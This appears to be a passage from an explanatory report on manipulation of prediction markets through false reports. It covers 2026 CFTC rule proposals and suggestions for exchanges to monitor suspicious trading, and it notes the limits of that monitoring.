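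By the same day, the White House was reviewing a broader rule on the oversight of these markets (Jarvis, 2026, *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review*). In December the CFTC proposed further rules on advertising and incentive programmes. *CFTC Proposes Prediction Market Incentive, Marketing Rules* (Jarvis and Keely, 2026) describes them as part of a larger package to protect retail investors.

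Better trading records could help investigators connect a false report to the person who profited from it. Mondaq expects exchanges to notice suspicious trading before regulators do, and says they routinely refer cases to the CFTC. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, proposes that platforms look for unusual trades that coincide with coordinated information campaigns, and that traders disclose large positions in sensitive markets. An exchange could search for accounts that bought shortly before a false report and sold soon after it. But it sees only its own customers' trades, and an attacker can bet on a related share or use an anonymous account on an overseas platform.

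Monitoring trades also can't find an attacker who never bets on the question, as apparently happened with the fake Median Strategies polls.
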